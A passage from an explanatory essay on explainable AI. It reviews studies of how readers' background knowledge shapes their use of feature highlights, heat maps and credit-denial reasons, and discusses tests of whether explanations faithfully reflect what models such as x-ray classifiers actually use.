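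One of the paper's examples shows, perhaps unintentionally, how a reader's intuition can mislead them. A model that detects fake hotel reviews treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The paper first presents the word as one that readers would recognise as irrelevant, so a prediction based on it is more likely to be wrong. It later explains why the word is informative. The fake reviews came from writers paid to invent stays at Chicago hotels, and people who make up a story give fewer details, such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who trusted the intuition that the word is irrelevant would reject correct predictions.

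A reader who works out the second explanation has learned something new about fake reviews. Chen and colleagues call this expanding a person's intuitions. But the highlight only shows the word. To get from the word to the explanation, the reader has to know something about how people lie.

### An experiment with the names removed

To test the role of intuition, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Of these, 136 saw each person's age and level of education. The other 106 couldn't draw on intuition because they saw only "feature A" and "feature B", with values such as 0.85 and 0.13. Everyone judged eight profiles with the help of an AI prediction and a highlight showing which feature had mattered more. The team had invented the predictions and highlights so they could control how well these fitted what people believe about income.

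The researchers expected people to follow the AI more often when the features were anonymous, since they would have no intuitions about them. The main text supports this, reporting agreement rates of 70.64% for anonymous features and 54.32% for named ones. But the appendix breaks down the anonymous group's answers by profile, and those figures average only about 45%. If the breakdown is right, removing the names made people agree with the AI less. It is hard to put much weight on this result without knowing which figure is correct.

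The other results concern 70 participants who saw the real features and held two beliefs: that education matters more than age, and that income rises with both. They agreed with the AI this often:

| Profile | AI prediction | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree, aged 23–26 | Above $50,000 | 86% | 74% |
| Master's degree, aged 23–26 | Below $50,000 | 29% | 33% |
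| Middle school, aged 46–49 | Below $50,000 | 96% | 93% |
| Middle school, aged 46–49 | Above $50,000 | 16% | 17% |

The first and third rows are the best test of the highlight's effect, because these participants would probably have made the same predictions themselves. Across the two rows, agreement averaged 90.71% when the AI highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age, so a highlight that clashed with people's beliefs lowered agreement by about 7 percentage points. The prediction mattered far more, as participants mostly rejected predictions that conflicted with their own view, whichever feature the AI highlighted.

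Chen and colleagues present the experiment as supporting evidence that intuitions affect how people respond to explanations, and they acknowledge that it doesn't directly validate their theorems. It measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show that intuitions helped anyone catch a mistake.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first topic.

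Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction. A control group saw only the prediction. The others also saw one of four explanations:

- how much each feature matters to the model overall
- how much each feature contributed to this prediction
- similar past cases
- a change to the input that would have produced a different prediction

Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The results differed greatly between the two tasks. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a later article on this research, covers three randomised experiments. Many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims on tasks that people knew little about, but scores for each feature's contribution achieved more of them on familiar tasks, even when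 the model was complex.

These results are mostly what Chen and colleagues would predict, though worse. Under their first theorem, explanations can improve people's understanding of the model even when those people have no intuitions about the task. Many of the explanations on unfamiliar tasks didn't do that either. The theorem describes only what a perfectly rational reader could learn, and real readers may need some familiarity with the subject just to remember what the model does with it.

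Wang and Yin assigned explanations at random but couldn't assign knowledge at random, and their tasks about forests and defendants differ in many ways besides how much participants knew. They also relied on participants' own reports of what they knew, and someone who feels familiar with crime may not be good at predicting it.

How familiar a task is also depends on what it is compared with. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) treated predicting reoffending as less intuitive than guessing people's occupations from short biographies. Online workers overrode wrong AI predictions more often on the occupation task. On the reoffending task, even a simple model could confuse them, because it associated violent crimes with defendants who keep to the terms of their release before trial.

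Some familiarity with the subject may not be enough to make explanations useful. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan et al. (2021) asked people to predict income and reoffending, which most people have opinions about. Seeing AI predictions tended to make their decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding explanations helped. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which compares many experiments of this kind, concludes that explanations rarely enable people and AI together to do better than either alone.

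An explanation that improves people's decisions doesn't necessarily teach them anything about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. All three kinds of explanation improved their decisions, including heat maps that highlighted words at random. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so they can't have helped people by showing what it relied on. The reanalysis found that most of the possible benefit of explanations lay in helping people use information already in the text.

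Experts may want something different from the online workers in most of these experiments. Research on AI for kidney transplants, based on interviews, workshops and a literature review, found that experts such as surgeons prefer few or no explanations in easy cases. Almost everyone involved wanted access to explanations in hard cases. This seems sensible, since a surgeon who already knows the answer gains little from an explanation. But these findings are about preferences, and don't show that explanations improve experts' decisions.

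### Reasons for refusing a loan

Ordinary people are most likely to encounter a feature highlight when they apply for credit. Lenders in the United States have to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

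But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had lived there for too short a time. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The rule requires almost exactly what explainable AI researchers call a feature highlight, and applicants have to work out for themselves why the feature mattered.

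Applicants don't learn the comparison behind the reasons either. The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for choosing them, and says that others are acceptable if they give similar results. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These are two different reference inputs, and they can produce different reasons. Suppose the points are as follows:

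| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 20 | 35 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 10 short on length of employment, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 20 and 25, so length of employment becomes the main reason.

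In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew many guidance documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes one about notices for decisions based on complex algorithms and another about the proper use of sample forms. Lenders lost some official advice, but the regulation still requires them to give specific and accurate reasons in their notices.

The CFPB then amended the regulation itself in April 2026. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB removed the "effects test" and declared that the underlying law does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. It also narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes. The changes took effect on July 21, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. None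 of them concerns the reasons in a denial notice.

### What the applicant has to know

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) ask what someone would need to know to use a notice giving the principal reasons for a decision, or a counterfactual explanation such as "had you earned $5,000 more, you would have been approved". Both seem easy to act on only because readers fill in some domain knowledge and a rough causal model of how their actions would change the features.

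Their main example involves income and length of employment. To put numbers on it, suppose a lender takes an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, adds five points for each year in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 70. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 65. The advice to earn $5,000 more is correct as far as the formula goes.

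| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | 3 | 65 | Rejected |
| Takes a better-paid job | $60,000 | 0 | 60 | Rejected |
| Waits a year and gets a small raise | $51,000 | 4 | 71 | Approved |

The better-paid job raises the applicant's income by twice the recommended amount but leaves them worse off, because changing jobs resets their length of employment. If the explanation mentioned only income, the applicant might not know that length of employment counted.

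The right advice also depends on things that aren't in the model. An applicant who needs a loan now can't wait a year. Another may want to change jobs for better health insurance, so a recommendation to stay put has a drawback that the lender doesn't see. It can also be unclear whether a higher value of a feature helps or hurts the applicant. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that scores people higher if they have spent two to four years in their job than if they have spent five or more. Someone who reads "length of employment" on a notice would probably assume that longer is better.

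A lender that tried to learn enough about each applicant to give good advice would have to collect information about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because lenders would invade people's privacy to give them more control over their lives. Lenders could instead offer applicants several alternative changes, or a tool for trying out changes themselves, so that applicants can apply their own knowledge. But if lenders reveal enough in this way, they may reveal the whole model.

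This is a strong argument about advice but less clearly one about explanation, because "your income was too low for this formula" is a true and fairly complete answer to someone who only asks why the total was 65.

Barocas and colleagues show that good advice can be a bad explanation. Counterfactual explanations usually point to whatever is easiest to change. If a decision depended mostly on something the applicant can't change, such as race, an explanation that recommends paying off a credit card would hide the main reason for it.

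Applicants also know things that can expose a mistake. For example, only the applicant may know that the lender has the wrong start date for their job. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the applicant's knowledge helps reveal an error that an explanation of the model could not reveal by itself. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

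Other problems are invisible to any one applicant. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Someone who reads "length of employment" on a notice can't tell whether the lender's model uses it as a sign of steady income or as a proxy for membership of some group. To find out, they would need data on many applicants and some knowledge of how employment differs between groups.

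### Filling the gap with a story

When an explanation leaves out the reason, people usually supply one themselves. An applicant who reads "length of employment" in a bank's notice may conclude that the bank considers them unreliable, even though that isn't in the notice and the model may have no feature that corresponds to reliability.

Jacovi and Goldberg examine this habit in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. When a person highlights part of a text, we assume they had a purpose. They may have marked everything their decision rests on, as a summary, or they may have decided first and then marked some supporting evidence. Readers make similar assumptions about a program's highlights, although the program may have selected the words in a way that fits neither purpose.

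Jacovi and Goldberg are partly concerned with models that work in two stages, where the first selects some words from a text and the second classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words seem certain to be a faithful explanation, because the second stage receives nothing else, but they can still mislead a reader. Since the two stages learn together, the first could learn to select a comma whenever a review is positive and a full stop whenever it is negative. The output would depend on that mark, but a reader who took it for a summary of the review would be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that an explanation has to identify the real causes of the output and also match the purpose that readers will attribute to it.

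People don't seem to notice when their reading of a highlight misleads them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular XAI methods thought the highlighted information was helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions. These participants stood in for the people who normally do this work, but the professional fraud analysts and other participants in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study also became more confident with explanations without becoming more accurate.

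Doctors are not immune. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians in the US to diagnose patients described in short case histories with chest x-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, so that they relied on irrelevant facts such as a patient's age. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed from that baseline, in percentage points:

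| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 percentage points of the loss caused by the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. They should have recovered most of it if clinicians had used the heat maps to recognise that the models were biased.

Going by Chen and colleagues' result, these clinicians had the kind of knowledge a reader needs. They knew what pneumonia looks like on an x-ray and could have asked why the model was using a different part of the image. Knowledge of the task makes it possible to catch a model's mistake, but only if the reader uses it to question the explanation. The reader can just as easily use it to find reasons why the explanation makes sense, and an expert can probably find more such reasons than a beginner can.

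## How background knowledge changes the evaluation of explanations

Experts can find good reasons for a bad explanation, so their approval is weak evidence that it is right. Researchers have other tests, but none measures the quality of an explanation in general. Each test suits explanations of one particular thing, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another without contradiction.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, contrast two questions a rejected loan applicant might have: why the system denied them credit, and why they are not creditworthy. Suppose the explanation is that their postcode lowered their score. Someone can check this as an answer to the first question by changing the postcode and running the model again, but checking it as an answer to the second requires knowing who repays loans and why.

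### Five common tests

| Test | What a good result shows | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the highlighted inputs | The model's output depends on them | What to put in their place |
| Randomize the model's weights | The explanation depends on what the model learned | How to measure the similarity of two explanations |
| Compare with regions that experts marked | The explanation agrees with the experts | Which parts of the input are signs of the condition |
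| Ask people to predict the model's output | People have learned how the model behaves | How well people predict without the explanation |
| Measure people's decisions on the real task | The explanation is useful to them | The true answers, and what these people already know |

In a deletion test, researchers remove the inputs with the highest scores and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. They treat a large fall as a sign that the explanation is faithful. But the result, like the feature scores, depends on the reference input that fills the gaps. If researchers black out part of an x-ray, the model may fail because the image looks strange rather than because information is missing. They can avoid this by retraining the model on images with the same gaps, but then they are testing a different model from the one explained. Haufe and colleagues add that Shapley values are also built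 on removing inputs, so the method and the test share limitations.

The weight randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no knowledge of the subject. *High throughput saliency-based quantification of grape powdery mildew at the microscopic level* describes how researchers first compute a heat map for a trained network. They then replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compute a new map after each replacement. As the network loses what it learned, its maps should look less and less like the original. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applied the test to eight methods. Five failed on one set of medical images and two on another.

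Failing this test is a serious fault, because a map that stays the same when the network's training is erased can't be describing what the network learned. Passing means much less, since a program that used the weights to generate random blots would also pass easily.

When people predict a model's output, their own knowledge of the subject can hide what they learned from the explanation. Suppose a person and a model each sort 90% of images correctly into two classes, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images even if the person ignores the explanation. This is why Colin and colleagues needed a baseline group that saw no heat maps. It also helps to test people on cases where the model is wrong or relies on something unexpected, since knowing the subject doesn't help them predict the output in those cases.

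People's decisions on the real task are the best evidence that an explanation is useful, but they don't reliably show that it is faithful, since even random highlights improved decisions about deceptive texts. When decisions don't improve as hoped, it is also hard to tell whether the explanation is unfaithful or its readers lack the intuitions that Chen and colleagues showed they need.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that randomizing weights, altering inputs and retraining test different aspects of faithfulness, and that a method may pass some of these tests and fail others.

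### Heat maps of chest x-rays

CheXlocalize, a benchmark from 2022, compares heat maps with regions that radiologists outlined on chest x-rays. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, seven widely used heat-map methods consistently did worse than radiologists when the team behind the benchmark tested them on ten conditions. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the team's leaders, saying the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

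In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) tested their own network on the benchmark's images. They also applied Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, to an ordinary network. The hit rate in the table is the share of cases in which the brightest point of a map, or the point a radiologist chose, lies inside the outlined region.

| Condition | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologist |
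|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

A map can miss the outline for several reasons. It may be wrong about the network, or it may correctly show that the network used something outside the outline. It may also be too coarse. The Decoder reports that some maps had only 14 × 14 points, stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide, so each point covered more than 140 pixels of the width. The outline itself may also be a poor standard. For consolidation, the radiologist hit the outlined region only about half the time, no more often than Grad-CAM did. For an enlarged heart, radiologists outline the whole heart, whereas a network may respond mainly to its edges.

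Wienholt and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how badly the comparison can go wrong. X-rays usually carry a small "R" or "L" to mark the patient's right or left side. In their example, every image with a fracture has an "R", every image without one has an "L", and a network classifies images only by the letter. One explanation method correctly highlights the letter, while another highlights bones at random and sometimes hits a fracture. The second method gets the higher hit rate, although its maps have nothing to do with what the network did.

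Real networks take similar shortcuts. Wienholt and colleagues cite a study in which a network sometimes used these letters to detect pneumonia. In one of their own examples, a network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and all four heat-map methods highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the tubes often appear in images of the condition, but they don't show that the lung is still collapsed. A comparison with experts' outlines would count the highlight as an error, but someone who knows what the tube is for learns from the highlight why the diagnosis was wrong.

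MedicalPatchNet rules out an unfaithful heat map as a cause of misses. It cuts each x-ray into 64 squares, scores every square separately and averages the scores to reach its diagnosis. The heat map displays these same scores, so it accurately shows which squares counted. Its hit rate is still far below the radiologist's, so much of the gap must come from what the network responds to or from the size of the squares.

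Wienholt and colleagues nevertheless present MedicalPatchNet's higher average hit rate as a gain in interpretability. This is hard to reconcile with their thought experiment, and the Grad-CAM maps came from a different network, which may have used different parts of the images. The ranking also depends on which cases are included. Measured by the overlap of whole regions, MedicalPatchNet did better than Grad-CAM when the networks' mistakes were included (0.069 against 0.052), but worse on correctly detected cases alone (0.168 against 0.227).

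Because so many causes are possible, researchers can explain away almost any result. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports that a network's heat maps and pathologists' outlines shared on average only 8% of their combined area. If the two regions are equally large, about 15% of each lies inside the other. The paper calls this overlap "partial but clinically relevant" and attributes the mismatch to the limits of the heat-map method. It concludes that the network uses genuine signs of disease, but it is hard to think of an overlap that would have counted against that conclusion.

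### A feature that only removes noise

Deletion tests don't depend on experts' outlines, but they can also mislead, as Haufe and colleagues show with suppressor variables. Suppose a signal is +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it, and a noise term is +1 or −1 at random. The model receives x₁, which is the signal plus the noise, and x₂, which is the noise alone. In the earlier medical example, x₁ would be a blood pressure reading and x₂ the part of it due to age. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. With (0,0) as the reference input, the four possible patients look like this:

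| Signal | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | Output with x₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 2 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −2 |

x₂ alone does not help predict the disease, because half the patients have the disease whether x₂ is 1 or −1. Yet it gets the whole score in the second and third rows. Deleting it reduces accuracy from 100% to 75%, because the model can then only guess when its output is 0. Retraining does not help, because no model can exceed 75% with x₁ alone. A method that highlights x₂ therefore looks faithful on the deletion test, with or without retraining.

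Haufe and colleagues derive a criterion from such cases, which they call the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target, here the disease. Saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all lack it. Haufe and colleagues consider it necessary for several common uses of the scores, such as diagnosing faults in a model, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. They don't consider it sufficient, because a feature associated with the disease may be a cause of it, an effect of it or the result of a shared cause.

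Checking the criterion requires data that include the true outcomes, but no medical training. The Pattern method satisfies it in this example by computing each feature's covariance with the model's output across patients, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

One kind of Shapley value also gives x₂ a score of zero, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). It divides up R² rather than a single output. R² measures how well the model predicts the target over all patients, and is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. If researchers keep the trained model and set missing features to 0, R² is 0 with neither feature, 0 with x₁ alone, −1 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. Adding x₂ first changes R² by −1 and adding it second changes it by +1, so its score, the average of the two, is 0.

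That zero averages cases where x₂ hurts and cases where it helps, and it depends on not retraining the model. If researchers fit a new model for each set of features, R² is 0.5 with x₁ alone and 0 with x₂ alone, so x₂ scores 0.25.

### Whether the noise matters to the model

One objection is that x₂ does matter to the model, since changing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed changes the output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target, and x₂ has only the first. Haufe and colleagues accept that some people need the first kind. For example, a developer who wants to drop unused inputs has to know that dropping x₂ would make the predictions worse.

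It is debatable what it means to say that the model "uses" x₂. In the world, the noise affects both measurements. If the noise changes from 1 to −1 while a patient stays ill, the inputs change from (2, 1) to (0, −1) and the output remains 1. The weight on x₂ makes the model insensitive to the noise.

If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another measurement, such as a biased test score. An auditor who saw only a high importance score for sex might demand that the input be removed, even if it made the model fairer. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor needs to know how the data arose, although checking whether sex is associated with performance at all can help.

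The criterion has a gap of its own because it considers each feature separately. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population has each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. Under Haufe and colleagues' criterion, neither variant should get a score. Yet Haufe and colleagues mention hidden interactions between genetic factors as something people hope XAI will discover.

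*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes a similar case in a benchmark of artificial images, where the class depends on a combination of two shapes. The researchers counted the pixels of both shapes as important because they had built the link to the class into the images. Nobody can label the important features in real patient data this way without already knowing about the interaction.

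Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods on these images. Many found the important pixels no better than an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using any information about the model.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience*, which members of the same group published in 2026, tests a well-known success of attribution methods. In 2019, researchers saw a heat map highlight a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Because the watermark was more common in pictures of horses than in pictures of cars, they concluded that the method had exposed a shortcut. But nobody had checked whether the map would have looked the same for a network without the shortcut.

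The experiment used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, in three versions:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of each had it.
- In the third version, no picture had it.

The team trained networks on each version and confirmed that those trained on the confounded version had learned the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on confounded test pictures but only 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

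The team then showed every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods. For each picture, they divided the average importance of the watermarked area by that of the whole image. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks. It was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced group explained only 2% to 3%.

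The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without it. It did lower their performance, from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had it. A balanced network may also use the watermark to subtract it from the picture, as the earlier model uses x₂. Some of the high scores could therefore be faithful, but they would still mislead anyone who took a highlighted watermark as evidence of a shortcut, as researchers did with the map of the horses.

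Another result is harder to defend. The team repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that high values meant dark instead of bright. The pictures were the same and the networks performed about as well, but for three of the five methods the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. For one of the three, Integrated Gradients, this happened only in networks that had seen watermarks during training. The reference input may be part of the reason. A common default is an all-zero image, which is black under the usual coding and white under the inverted one, and a bright watermark differs much more from black than from white.

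*Feature salience* tested only one type of network, used the methods' default settings and ignored whether a score was positive or negative. Its results cast doubt on how people read similar maps, but they don't show that every attribution method fails on every model. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight heart-monitor wires and written annotations, and cautiously suggests that the network may be relying on them. But wires and letters also stand out sharply from the lungs, so the maps might highlight them even if the network doesn't rely on them. To find out, someone would have to edit them out of the images and see whether the predictions change.

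### Deciding first what an explanation should show

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to prevent such misreadings by changing how researchers evaluate explanations. Because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with, Schuster and Boge suggest relying on agreement. Each method should first give consistent explanations across relevant variations of its own use, and different methods should then give the same explanation in comparable contexts.

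Agreement between methods would not have helped with the watermark, since all five highlighted it. Schuster and Boge add the second requirement because methods can agree and all be wrong. That requirement would have caught part of the problem if inverting the colours counts as a relevant variation. But deciding which variations are relevant for medical images takes knowledge of both the software and the medicine.

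Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first ask users what they need to know, then define that need formally, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data for which they know the right answer. Only then would researchers improve secondary qualities such as robustness. The strength of this proposal is that it allows researchers to show that an explanation is wrong. Its first two steps are weak because no proof can show that a formal definition captures what a doctor wanted. The tests are also limited, because artificial data never include everything that matters about real patients.

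Moshkovitz and colleagues require less of each paper. Their checklist has five items: a precise definition of the goal, a claim that some experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. Applying the second item resolves most of the dispute about x₂. Testing refutes the claim that x₂ by itself helps to tell who is ill, but not the claim that editing x₂ alone changes the model's output. "x₂ is important" could mean either, so no experiment can refute it until someone specifies which.

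They also want researchers to check whether automatic scores for qualities such as stability or brevity predict how well people do on a particular task, instead of assuming these qualities are always good. This seems a sensible way to reduce the number of user studies needed, though a score that works for one group of readers may fail for another with different background knowledge.

Current practice falls well short of these proposals. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. They found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve, and 11% included a user study. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 said they compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality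 of an explanation.

Martens and colleagues also make quality depend on the goal, the audience and the context, but they define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. By that definition alone, a plausible explanation could count as good even if it were unfaithful. For example, a map highlighting a broken bone would fit a radiologist's mental model very well, even if the network used only the letter "R". Martens and colleagues list unfaithfulness among the causes of harm, so they evidently want explanations to be faithful too. Moshkovitz and colleagues are clearer about this, treating faithfulness as necessary in most cases, with an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

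### Faithful to the model, correct about the domain

In the fracture example, suppose one network has learned to recognise breaks in bones, and another reads only the letter. Each network's heat map can be judged by both standards. It is faithful if it marks what the network used, and correct about the domain if it marks a real sign of a fracture.

| | Correct about fractures | Wrong about fractures |
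|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The network uses the break, and the map marks the break. *Test:* editing the break out of the image lowers the fracture score, and a radiologist confirms that the bone was broken. | The network uses the letter, and the map marks the letter. *Test:* changing "R" to "L" reverses the prediction, and a radiologist knows that the letter only shows the side of the body. |
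| **Unfaithful** | The network uses the letter, but the map marks the break. *Test:* editing out the break changes nothing, while changing the letter reverses the prediction. | The network uses the letter, but the map marks a healthy rib. *Test:* altering the rib changes nothing, and a radiologist finds no break there. |

Comparing the maps with experts' outlines can't distinguish the two in the left-hand column, because both mark the break. Editing the image can distinguish them, but telling the two faithful maps apart still requires someone who knows what a fracture looks like. Even the editing requires some of that knowledge, because a clumsy repair could leave an edge that the network classifies as a break.

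The unfaithful map that highlights a real break is probably the easiest to miss. It looks right to a radiologist, and the network's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). The network would keep scoring well until it was used on x-rays from a hospital that places its letters differently.
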